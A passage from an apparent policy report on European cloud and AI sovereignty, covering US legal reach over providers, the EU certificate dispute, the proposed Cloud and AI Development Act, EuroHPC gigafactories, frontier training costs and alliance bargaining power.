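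Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. His answer described the law, so any American provider that controls the data would have to give the same one. It was politically damaging because American providers had been advertising European data centres as a solution.

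The case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, concerns loss of service rather than disclosure. President Trump sanctioned him in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

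In both versions, Khan lost his account and his colleagues kept theirs. It is unclear whether Microsoft cut him off or the court did so to protect everyone else's service, but the sanctions had the same effect either way. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package that the German government supports.

In April 2025, just before the story broke, Microsoft tried to reassure European governments. It promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, to put that promise into its contracts with governments, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost in court. This is more than most suppliers offer. But Microsoft would have to comply with an order while the case was pending unless a judge suspended the order, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order it received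 in June 2026.

### The certificate that never came

In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft an EU-wide security certificate, known as EUCS, intended to make cloud services easier to compare. A dispute began when later drafts added sovereignty conditions for the highest grade. Providers would need to have their headquarters in the EU, keep data there and be free of control by any non-EU company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not have met those conditions directly.

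France, whose national certificate already contained similar rules, led the supporters. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and several others feared higher prices, worse services and a trade dispute with Washington. A draft in March 2024 dropped the conditions and required providers only to disclose which laws applied to them. Airbus, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and other companies protested.

France had little reason to accept this compromise, because it could keep its own strict scheme if no EUCS was adopted. Under EU law, a European certificate replaces national ones that cover the same ground, so a weak EUCS could have abolished the French scheme.

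The scheme had still not come into force by June 2026, when the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) proposed a way round the dispute. The Commission now considers cybersecurity certificates unsuitable for addressing foreign control, so it wants to resume work on a purely technical EUCS and put the sovereignty conditions in a separate law. But the states that opposed the conditions in the certificate can oppose them again in the law.

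### American software under European owners

Governments that wanted both Microsoft's software and European control have turned to hybrids, in which a European company runs an American company's cloud software. In 2021, Orange and the consultancy Capgemini announced Bleu, which is based on Microsoft's technology, and Thales announced S3NS, its venture with Google. In Germany, SAP owns Delos, which runs Microsoft's cloud for public administration.

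In a hybrid, the European owner holds the data, employs the administrators and owns or rents the data centre. The American partner sends software updates, which local staff inspect and then install. An American court can order Microsoft to produce data it controls, but in a properly separated hybrid Microsoft controls no customer data. France's 24% limit on non-European ownership of a certified provider is meant to guarantee that separation.

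These arrangements take time to build. S3NS received its French certificate only in December 2025, four years after its announcement. The arrangements also leave the customer dependent on the American partner for updates.

AI makes that dependence greater. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced that they would offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through Delos. German ownership could keep officials' questions away from OpenAI, but it could not stop Washington from requiring a licence for the next model, as Washington did with Anthropic's in June 2026. A hybrid therefore protects data well but does little to guarantee access to new versions. The same is true of the disconnected systems that Google sells to defence ministries.

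### Which explanations hold up

The best-supported explanation is that governments did not commit to buying. The French state invested in Cloudwatt and Numergy but guaranteed them no orders, and in 2019 its own platform for medical research data, the Health Data Hub, chose Microsoft. Gaia-X had no orders to give. France's national audit office reached a related conclusion in 2025, which Belião summarises as saying that France now had a strategy but still had to close the gap between strategy and adoption.

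The German provider StackIT shows how a committed customer can help a cloud business grow. It belongs to the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, and began by serving the group's own businesses. Like Amazon's cloud business, it therefore had large, demanding users before it sold to outsiders. The group is now investing €11 billion in a data centre in eastern Germany.

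Customers also had good reasons to prefer American services. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) attributes the hyperscalers' lead to the scale of their infrastructure, their wide range of services and how deeply those services are built into customers' systems. This explanation fits every case. Cloudwatt mainly offered basic servers and storage while Amazon was adding databases and analysis tools, and the hybrids exist because public bodies wanted Microsoft's and Google's software. A promise to buy European services would not have closed the quality gap immediately, but the revenue could have paid for some improvements.

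Low investment recurs just as consistently, but it is partly a result of the other two factors. By Belião's figures, Cloudwatt and Numergy together were to have €450 million in capital, about a ninth of the €4 billion that Microsoft has since committed to French data centres alone. Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market* reports that the three American leaders run more than 140 very large data centres in Europe. The American companies could finance these because they already had customers. Cloudwatt and Numergy had few, so more capital would probably have bought them more idle machines.

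National rivalry blocked the EU certificate. It explains much less about why Gaia-X fell short, since France and Germany launched that project together, and nothing about why Cloudwatt and Numergy did, since both were French.

Two popular explanations apply only to Gaia-X. Some critics say it wrote standards when Europe needed a product, but Cloudwatt had a product and still failed. Others blame the admission of American companies. That may have slowed the work and certainly cost the project support, but keeping them out would not have given Gaia-X a cloud to sell. Both criticisms also rely on hindsight about the project's purpose, since its founders had planned common rules. The criticism of Cloudwatt and Numergy doesn't rely on hindsight, because rivals warned the government in 2012.

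Europe's cloud industry shows signs of recent growth. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) covers 66 European cloud suppliers, some of them newly launched. Nextcloud says demand for its products has risen fivefold since President Trump's second term began, and Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, according to Le Monde Informatique. These are the companies' own figures, and interest does not always lead to revenue. TelecomTV's *Europe’s cloud players are minnows on their home turf* predicts that European firms will remain specialists in sovereign services without gaining much overall market share.

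A defence ministry needs only a few European cloud providers that are secure, solvent and competent enough to run its systems. A specialist provider can meet these requirements without leading the market.

Public buyers have also begun to commit money. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, to groups led by Post Telecom of Luxembourg, Proximus of Belgium, StackIT and Scaleway. The Dutch government has signed a framework agreement with StackIT, and the Danish railways and several Swiss federal bodies now include sovereignty in their tenders. The Commission's contracts are worth at most €30 million a year, about 0.3% of what European providers already earn at home. They matter mainly as a reference the winners can show other governments.

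### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed a much larger commitment, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would require every public body in the EU to use cloud services that meet one of four "Union assurance levels". The table combines the Commission's rules with the descriptions of each level in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

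| Level | Main condition | Who checks it | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider itself | Public bodies whose work does not affect public order |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | An independent auditor | Less critical work that affects public order |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | An independent auditor | More sensitive work, including EU classified information |
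| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | An independent auditor | The most critical work, including defence |

Governments would have a year from the act's entry into force to assess which activities affect public order and which level each one needs. If an assessment showed that a service was inadequate, the public body using it would have to switch to another within 12 months. The Commission could overrule a government that chose too low a level.

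The proposal also favours European technology in tenders for innovative cloud and AI systems, but only slightly. The Commission suggests giving "European added value" at most 15 points out of 120, and the criterion may not decide the contract. A French or Polish ministry comparing Mistral with Gemini could still choose Gemini on quality.

The Cloud and AI Development Act remains a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text, and Parliament presented a report on the act on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes support from several European groups and complaints, mostly from outside the EU, that the plan is discriminatory. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, warns that it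 risks fragmenting the market (Peters, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, 2026).

Other critics expect the law to change too little. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that the Commission treats dependence as an information-security risk to be assessed activity by activity, and that this approach is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European suppliers. The concern is reasonable, since the Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels.

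The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, let the plan proceed but asked for a clearer account of what it would cost to move systems between clouds and more detail on the uncertainties around the unfinished EU certificate.

### Whether the act reaches defence

The Commission's draft lists defence among the activities that governments must assess, and defence bodies could buy only services at level 2, 3 or 4. The assessment method would also have to explain how governments are to use the highest level for the most critical activities, and the draft gives defence as the example.

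The act's levels apply to cloud services, not AI models, so a ministry could run an American or Chinese open-weight model on a level 4 cloud. Using a closed American model on an American company's cloud would be harder. If Google ran the system, for example, it would presumably fail the ownership condition at level 3. The Commission could make an exception for a provider from a country whose safeguards rule out unauthorised access and disruption of service, but the June export order would make it hard to argue that the United States qualifies. Level 4 has no such exception.

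The act would probably cover the Bundeswehr's disconnected Google clouds if Google operated them, because the EU's existing definition of cloud services includes private clouds that serve one customer. It is less clear whether the act would cover them if the Bundeswehr's own IT company ran the software. Bleu and S3NS have the right owners for level 3, but they rely on American code, which could exclude them from level 4. A rule against foreign interference anywhere in the supply chain, if read strictly, could also exclude nearly all AI data centres in Europe because they use American chips.

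The Commission's rules let a public body buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. A cyber agency that needed a frontier model available only on an American cloud could use the first exemption. A headquarters that wanted help with summaries would have a weaker case, because a Mistral model on a European cloud might well be adequate. But Raconteur warns that the rules could still push institutions towards certified providers that cannot handle serious AI work.

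Governments may resist the defence provisions most. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and France has already declared defence AI an essential security interest. States that bought American clouds for their armed forces are unlikely to welcome the Commission's power to overrule their choice of level. The Council could remove that power or exempt defence altogether.

Even if the text were adopted unchanged, its effects would come slowly. If it came into force at the end of 2027, governments would finish their assessments by the end of 2028 and any required moves by the end of 2029. The Bundeswehr is due to have both of its Google installations running by the end of 2027, two years earlier.

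## Europe's public computing programme and the cost of training at the frontier

The Cloud and AI Development Act would change what European governments may buy. The EU also pays for computing hardware. It has bought supercomputers jointly with its member states since 2018, and in July 2026 it invited companies to build much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. A state can run a model on a few dozen chips, but training a frontier model takes a site at least as large as a gigafactory.

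### What Europe has built

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in Luxembourg that pools EU and national money, runs Europe's public computing programme. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) reports that 12 supercomputers have already been deployed, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France. EuroHPC is also setting up 19 AI factories, which combine AI chips with staff who help small companies use them.

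These machines are modest by frontier standards. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which governs the programme, describes the most advanced AI factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". According to DevelopmentAid's *EIB and European Commission team up to finance AI gigafactories*, a gigafactory of 100,000 chips would have about four times as many as existing sites, which have around 25,000.

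| | Late 2026 | Public money | Who gets computing time | Defence work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | 12 deployed | Up to €4.1 billion from the EU for all of EuroHPC's work, which states must at least match | Researchers, companies and public bodies that apply | Mostly civil research money |
| AI factories | 19 in progress | Part of the same fund | Mainly start-ups and small firms, with free support | Mostly civil research money |
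| Gigafactories | None; companies are still bidding | About €1 billion firm from the EU, which states must match; up to €10 billion planned | Public bodies and small firms free on the EU's share; paying customers on the rest | No clause for or against |

### The gigafactory call

In February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories. The 2026 call covers up to seven. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 chips at four sites and 100,000 at three. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) gives a minimum of 100,000 at every site, but Open Future's figures are probably right because they come from the tender documents.

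The programme's headline figure is €30 billion, with €10 billion from governments and €20 billion from private investors, but much less than that is certain. The EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have not agreed. european.cloud (2026) reports that 18 states have joined the procurement, but their contributions are small. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

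Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that a private consortium has to finance and build each gigafactory, while the EU commits in advance to buy computing time once it opens. The EU's commitment is worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. If the equipment cost €4 billion and the EU and the states each committed 17%, the operator would have €1.36 billion of guaranteed sales, or about €270 million a year over five years. It would have to find other customers for the rest of the computing time.

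The Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The report dates from 22 October, and bidders for large contracts usually file in the last few days, so the lack of offers was less worrying than it sounds.

A more serious change came on 5 November, when EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the call's two lots to 4 February 2027 to give all member states time to finish their national budget procedures. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) adds that EuroHPC would disregard every bid already submitted, so companies had to submit again. The other lot closed on 3 December, and EuroHPC does not appear to have published how many bids it received.

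EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites working within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) therefore gave mid-2028 as the opening date. Sites in the delayed lot will probably not open before autumn 2028.

### Whether armed forces may use them

The regulation's article on gigafactories leaves open whether defence users qualify for access. It gives public bodies free use of the EU's share of computing time, and a defence ministry is a public body. But EuroHPC's governing board has to write separate rules for "projects and activities related to security", so a ministry cannot yet know what access it would get.

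The law's history is slightly discouraging. The European Parliament (2025) listed defence among the industries that need large amounts of computing, but the regulation the Council adopted names no industries. Horizon Europe, the research programme that supplies up to €1.66 billion of EuroHPC's money, has traditionally paid only for civil work. Attitudes are changing, though, and another Parliament text from the same year calls for more investment in defence and in technology with both civil and military uses.

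A defence ministry could probably get computing time most easily through its own government. Each state receives time in proportion to what it pays, and the board's special rules cover only the EU's share. France could presumably give some of its hours to its armed forces if the agreement with the site's operator allowed it.

Secret work is harder to do on a shared site. Open Future notes that the gigafactories will be open to customers worldwide, and that American hyperscalers may be among the largest. A defence ministry would want to do most of any training there on public text, then copy the weights to its own classified machines and finish training on secret documents. France has such a machine, Asgard.

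### Why the programme is late and small

In 2024, before the gigafactories existed, the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's AI spending for outdated and vague investment targets, poor coordination and weak monitoring, according to Heise's *EU Court of Auditors*. The gigafactory call at least sets a minimum number of chips, but the latest delay shows that coordination is still poor.

Shared funding explains that delay. The EU's money is available only if states match it, so the slowest national budget procedure set the timetable for an entire lot.

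The funding rules also spread the sites out, because each state pledges money for a gigafactory on its own territory and has little reason to support a better site elsewhere. EuroHPC expects the seven gigafactories to be in at least seven countries. A single bid can also span several countries. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a group including Nokia and Telia that would link sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia with one somewhere in Sweden. This suits inference, because each site can answer queries by itself. Training is harder to divide because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and long distances slow the exchange. The regulation requires at least one full-sized site in each group, which partly addresses this problem.

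Europe's high electricity prices add little to the cost of developing a frontier model, though they are often cited as an obstacle. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up 2 to 6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, so doubling the price of power would add at most 6% to the total. A slow grid connection can hold a project back much more than expensive power. Yet Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that neither the site nor the power supply was limiting his company's plans for a gigafactory.

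Reliance on imported chips has not visibly delayed the programme. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure supplies. All three companies are American, so the dependence matters more for what the programme can achieve than for when it starts. A US export order could stop deliveries to a gigafactory as easily as to a defence ministry.

EuroHPC wrote its access rules for a research programme, where many users share each machine. A developer of frontier models needs most of a large site for months. This is a large part of why the supercomputers and AI factories have not produced a frontier model, though they would have been too small to train one anyway. The regulation helps a little by letting EuroHPC give free computing time to developers of open frontier models, chosen by competition.

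Reserving time for public users causes a different problem in the gigafactories. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Höttges complained that operators would have to keep 60% of their capacity free for the public sector, while guaranteed purchases would fill at most 10 to 15% of the site. Höttges said his investors could not finance the resulting idle time. He was bargaining for better terms, so he had reason to make the tender sound bad, but his complaint is consistent with the tender's small guarantee and the lack of early bids.

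The most convincing explanation for the programme's small scale is therefore that it lacks a lead customer. An American laboratory that builds a data centre will use it from the first day, whereas a European consortium has to find most of its users elsewhere. Guaranteed public purchases would fill only a small part of the site, and the EU's tender requires bidders to show customer interest, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts. Telekom's Munich plant shows that such customers exist. It opened in February 2026 with industrial users such as Siemens and Daimler Truck, sold out within months, and is now doubling its number of chips. Telekom says it could get money, land and even power for more capacity, and that the main work is finding customers.

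A defence ministry that only ran models would use little of a gigafactory's capacity. On the earlier pessimistic estimate for Kimi K3, a force with 100,000 regular users would need about 3,000 chips, or 4% of the chips at one of the smaller sites. Armed forces could become a lead customer only if they paid to train models.

### Seven sites against one

Mistral is building its own data centre south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of power. It borrowed $830 million from seven banks to pay for the site, according to SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026). In July 2025 Elon Musk said the first batch of chips for Colossus 2, his AI company's site in Memphis, would number 550,000. That is about 40 times as many as Mistral's, though it was an announced total, not a count of working chips.

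| Site or programme | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, near Paris | 13,800 | Under construction by mid-2026 |
| One large EU gigafactory | At least 100,000 | Planned for 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | About 550,000 | First batch, as announced in 2025 |
| All seven EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 | Planned for 2028 |
| Leicht's joint developer | 3 million | Proposal |

At their minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories together would have slightly more chips than the first batch at one American site, but would have them about three years later. The European chips would be newer and faster, but they would be spread across seven sites, so the programme's largest single training run could use only about a sixth of them.

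It is also unclear whether €30 billion would buy 600,000 chips. That budget allows €50,000 for each chip and its share of the building, whereas Mistral borrowed about $60,000 per chip and Leicht assumed nearly $100,000. The Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site leaves no margin either.

Private and Gulf investors may build faster. Mistral wants 200 megawatts of data centre capacity across Europe by the end of 2027. With as many chips per megawatt as its first site, that would be about 63,000 chips, close to a medium gigafactory and ready sooner. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain is building eleven data centres of 200 megawatts each. If completed as planned, they would draw somewhat more power than all seven gigafactories with Mistral's number of chips per megawatt.

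These sites are still large enough for substantial training runs. The type of chip Mistral uses can perform about 2.5 million billion operations a second. If a training run achieved a third of that speed, Mistral's new centre could reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier developer, in about 100 days. A gigafactory would need two weeks. France may therefore soon host a frontier developer under California's definition, while the leading American companies move further ahead.

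### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the final training run for leading models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. This cost includes energy and the price of the chips, spread over their useful life. A later Epoch AI estimate, which covers only the years since 2020, is a factor of 3.5 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski use a similar range, from 2 to 3.5. Most of the models behind these trends date from 2024 or earlier, so applying the trends to the next four years is an extrapolation.

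The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Staff pay, including equity, accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs for the models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely. Laboratories also run many experiments before they settle on a design. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a small part of that went to the final runs of the models it released.

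Growth at this pace is hard for a government to budget for. Suppose keeping up costs 1 unit in the first year.

| Year | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 42.9 |
| Total | 23.0 | 59.6 |

A government that spends €1 billion in the first year must be ready to spend about €23 billion over four years on the slower trend and €60 billion on the faster one. The last year accounts for 60% of the total on the slower trend and 72% on the faster one. A finance ministry that expected each later year to cost about as much as the first would budget for only a small part of the programme.

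Even if Europe gave its whole €30 billion to a single developer, that developer could spend no more than €1.3 billion in the first year for the money to last four years if costs follow the slower trend, or €500 million if they follow the faster one. Both amounts are far below what OpenAI was already spending in 2024.

### What a follower can do

The cost of matching a level of performance that others have already reached falls quickly. Another Epoch AI paper from 2024, by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because researchers found better methods. At that rate, a model that took $1 billion of computing to train would take about $350 million a year later and $125 million after two years. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

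So a middle power can afford to train a good model, just not the best one, and on a fixed budget it would fall further behind each year. Suppose a state matched the leaders in one year and then kept its spending constant. It would benefit from better methods as they did, but their spending would also grow 2.4 times a year. On these two trends, the state would fall about five and a half months further behind every year, or six and a half if the leaders' spending grew 3.5 times a year. This generously assumes that the state learns each new method as soon as the leaders use it.

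The follower's model also has to compete with free ones. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on general tests, and a ministry could download it for free. A state that spent $125 million to reproduce a two-year-old system would end up with a model much worse than the free one, but it would gain skills, and its model would be neither Chinese nor American in origin.

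Public computing is therefore more useful to a defence ministry for adapting models than for training them from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open model at under $10 million, and even an AI factory is large enough for that work. The gigafactories would matter most if good open models stopped being available, since a European developer would then need a large site quickly, and building one takes at least two years or so.

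### Whether $500 billion would be enough

On these figures, Leicht's joint developer could probably reach the frontier but might not stay there. If its spending followed the slower trend, growing 2.4 times a year, $500 billion would last four years, with about $22 billion spent in the first and $300 billion in the fourth. Leicht would spend the money earlier, on chips that last several years, which makes the forecast of a frontier model about two years after launch plausible if the chips arrive on time. On the slower trend, the fifth year alone would cost about $720 billion, more than the first four together, and the member states would have to agree on it just as their first chips were wearing out. The leading laboratories would face the same bill and may not be able to pay it either. OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion for data centres in 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski note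 that most frontier laboratories carry a level of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate. If investors lost patience and spending levelled off, a coalition that had already built its data centres could stay close to the frontier for much less. If spending kept growing at 2.4 times a year, $500 billion would buy the coalition a model that matched the best for a few months, and then a large programme that trailed the leaders.

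## How each choice changes bargaining power within an alliance

A model weaker than the best available can still be worth its cost if it helps a state get better terms from the companies and governments that lead in AI. Those terms depend largely on what each side would have without a deal, so a ministry that buys, builds or downloads a model also changes its bargaining position with Washington.

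### How a state turns a network into a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that large global networks tend to grow lopsided, with a few hubs that have far more connections than the rest. Liberal scholars of international relations such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected globalisation to make states depend on one another, through networks with several hubs and imbalances that would shrink over time. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

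The state also needs laws and agencies that let it order network operators to hand over data or cut a country off. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. The United States and its allies could read those messages and exclude a country's banks if they agreed to, as they did with Iranian banks in 2012. On the internet, Washington could make American companies hand over data without asking any ally, but it had no institution that could order them to cut a country off.

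Frontier AI has hubs too. *The Compute Hierarchy*, published by the Abu Dhabi research institute TRENDS, puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 88% and three American companies' share of the cloud market at well over 60%. Until June 2026, models resembled the internet in Farrell and Newman's scheme, because American agencies could demand data but had never ordered a company to stop serving foreigners. The order to Anthropic to do so made models more like SWIFT, except that Washington needed no ally's agreement. A court could still overturn the order, because its legal basis was doubtful.

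Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice by the bargaining advantage it brings. Washington can have that advantage without cutting anyone off, as long as the other side knows that it could.

### What a fallback adds to a deal

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for how two parties divide the gains from a deal. In its simplest form, each side gets its fallback (what it would have without a deal) plus half of the value left after subtracting both fallbacks. If V is the deal's total value to both sides, A the ally's fallback and S the supplier's, the ally gets A + (V − A − S) / 2.

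Suppose an agreement to supply a frontier model is worth 100. If the talks fail, the supplier can sell the same computing time elsewhere and make 10, while the ally gets nothing. That leaves 90 to divide, and an equal split gives the ally 45 and the supplier 55. If the ally already runs a weaker model worth 60 to it, only 30 remains to divide, and the ally gets 60 plus 15, or 75.

The ally is 30 points better off with a fallback, even though it still buys the better model. Each point of the fallback's value adds half a point to what the ally gains from the deal, so a fallback can help without matching the best model. The table applies the same rule to other cases. All the numbers are invented, so they show only the direction of each effect.

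| Ally's position | Supplier's fallback | Ally's fallback | Ally gets | Most the ally should pay for its fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, with nothing in reserve | 10 | 0 | 45 | – |
| Runs an open model at home | 10 | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| Shares in a developer close to the frontier | 10 | 80 | 85 | 40 |
| Runs an open model, but Washington can do it 40 of harm elsewhere | 10 | 20 | 55 | 10 |

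If the open model costs 10 to run, the ally ends up with 65. Better terms alone justify this fallback as long as it costs less than 30. A one-in-ten risk of a cut-off raises that limit only to 33, so in this example most of the benefit comes while the supplier is still delivering. Upgrading from an open model to a share in a frontier developer is worth another 10, but Leicht's $500 billion project would cost more than a thousand times as much as machines to run open models.

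The rule assumes that both sides can wait equally long. An ally whose forces are under attack can't wait as long as its supplier, and a supplier short of chips may have other customers waiting. Either situation would leave the ally with less than half of what remains.

An ally's bargaining power also depends on whether its fallback already works. Game theorists distinguish between what a party has during negotiations and what it can get only by leaving them. If the ally would have to install its open model after talks collapsed, the supplier would need to offer it only 60, just enough to stop it from leaving. An ally already running the model can hold out for 75. A ministry should therefore have its fallback working before it negotiates.

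The most questionable assumption is that only two parties are involved. The company usually wants the sale, but the US government can forbid it for reasons that a higher price would not change. A fallback improves the terms a ministry gets from Google or Anthropic much more reliably than it changes an export decision.

The value of an open model also varies with the task. It might work well for summarising reports but poorly for finding software flaws, so the same ministry could bargain hard over a contract for the first and have to accept whatever it was offered for the second. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They expect American restrictions to tighten most if progress is fast and that gap is wide. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade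 Intelligence* argues that American leverage over allies lasts only while the gap stays large and allies find the terms of dependence credible.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

In the same formula, a threat works by lowering the other side's fallback. If carrying it out would hurt both sides equally, the losses cancel out and the division stays the same. An asset therefore gives a state bargaining power only if withholding it would hurt the other side more than the state itself.

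Chip-making equipment looks like the strongest asset, because ASML has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests how much this helped the Netherlands, using interviews with former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop ASML selling its next most advanced machines to China, and the Dutch introduced controls in June 2023. ASML shipped many more machines in the following months under new Dutch licences, and Washington got the Dutch to revoke some of those licences. Washington also extended its own controls to older Dutch-made models in October 2023.

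The American officials held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them, and none cited fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML makes its best machines under an American licence, with a light source from San Diego, so Dylan concludes that withholding the machines would have hurt the Dutch at least as much as the Americans. Dylan's conditions for real leverage are demanding. The stronger state must have no easy substitute, it must lose more from a cutoff than the weaker state does, and the weaker state must be able to survive retaliation in other fields such as finance or security.

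This was only one negotiation, and the Dutch were resisting a demand. Several states acting together might do better. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* also points to Taiwan's dominance in advanced chipmaking and South Korea's hold, through two companies, on the fast memory that AI chips need as sources of leverage. American companies could not replace all three suppliers for years. But Taiwan and South Korea rely heavily on American military support, so they are the least able to withstand retaliation.

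Chatham House's strategies for middle powers include specialisation, in which a state spends its money on becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, such as hardware, energy for data centres or a particular application. The state has to check who owns the result. According to the Bennett School in Cambridge (2026), Britain has invested in Isomorphic Labs to build on its strength in AI for drug design, but the company belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

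Europe, Japan and South Korea all have valuable industrial data. *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026) describes Siemens's large bet on industrial AI and the data that could give European manufacturers an edge. Brookings notes that companies can train a shared model on factory records without moving the raw data out of the plant. But data is awkward to bargain with, because its owner can't remove what a supplier's model has already learned from it.

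A data centre is easier to withhold, since the host controls its power supply. Leicht has argued that market access gives less leverage when computing is scarce. Juijn, who worked on the *Europe 2031* scenario, told Science Business that the EU would then struggle to enforce its AI Act, because enforcement relies on American companies wanting European customers (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). In the formula, scarcity raises the supplier's fallback, and if that fallback rose from 10 to 50, the ally would lose 20.

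Allies can also bargain with bases and intelligence. American forces relay drone signals through Ramstein in Germany, and Australia hosts the joint intelligence station at Pine Gap. The essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China and that the allies should use this as leverage. But Japan or Poland would endanger itself by closing an American base. Asking for something in return when Washington wants a new site or sensor is more credible than threatening to remove an existing one.

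### A bargain or a trap

Two 2026 proposals would trade such assets for access to frontier models. *Europe 2031* is a five-year scenario in which Europe pursues sovereignty but never acquires leverage. In 2028 the United States forces the Dutch to halt more ASML exports, and Europe gets nothing in return. A year later the United States rations frontier AI by country and halves the computing capacity that American cloud companies allocate to most of Europe. In 2031 it demands control of ASML.

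The scenario proposes that Europe make itself indispensable. Europe would let American providers help build tens of gigawatts of data centres under European jurisdiction, in return for guaranteed access. A small coalition led by the Netherlands, Germany and France would pool its bargaining power with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike points out that Europe's only leverage in the scenario is ASML, which it then loses.

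Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" treats manufacturing as another source of bargaining power for allies. American laboratories would supply models, and European manufacturers would supply data and expertise. Governments would subsidise joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that American laboratories cannot deliver new medicines or robots without partners to test and manufacture them. Allies would capture some of the growth and, in Leicht's words, "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". The partnerships would be exclusive on both sides, so that neither partner could exploit the other. The proposal follows Leicht's earlier argument in *Forging a Pax Silica* that neither shared values nor strategic logic keeps alliances steady, so they need "hard leverage and mutual dependency".

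In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects even the term "middle power", because it puts Europe in the position of a supplicant. She argues that Europe has the factories and the expertise, and should build its own stack to run them on. Otherwise, she argues, it will move its dependence from the cloud into the factory and hand most of the profit to the Americans.

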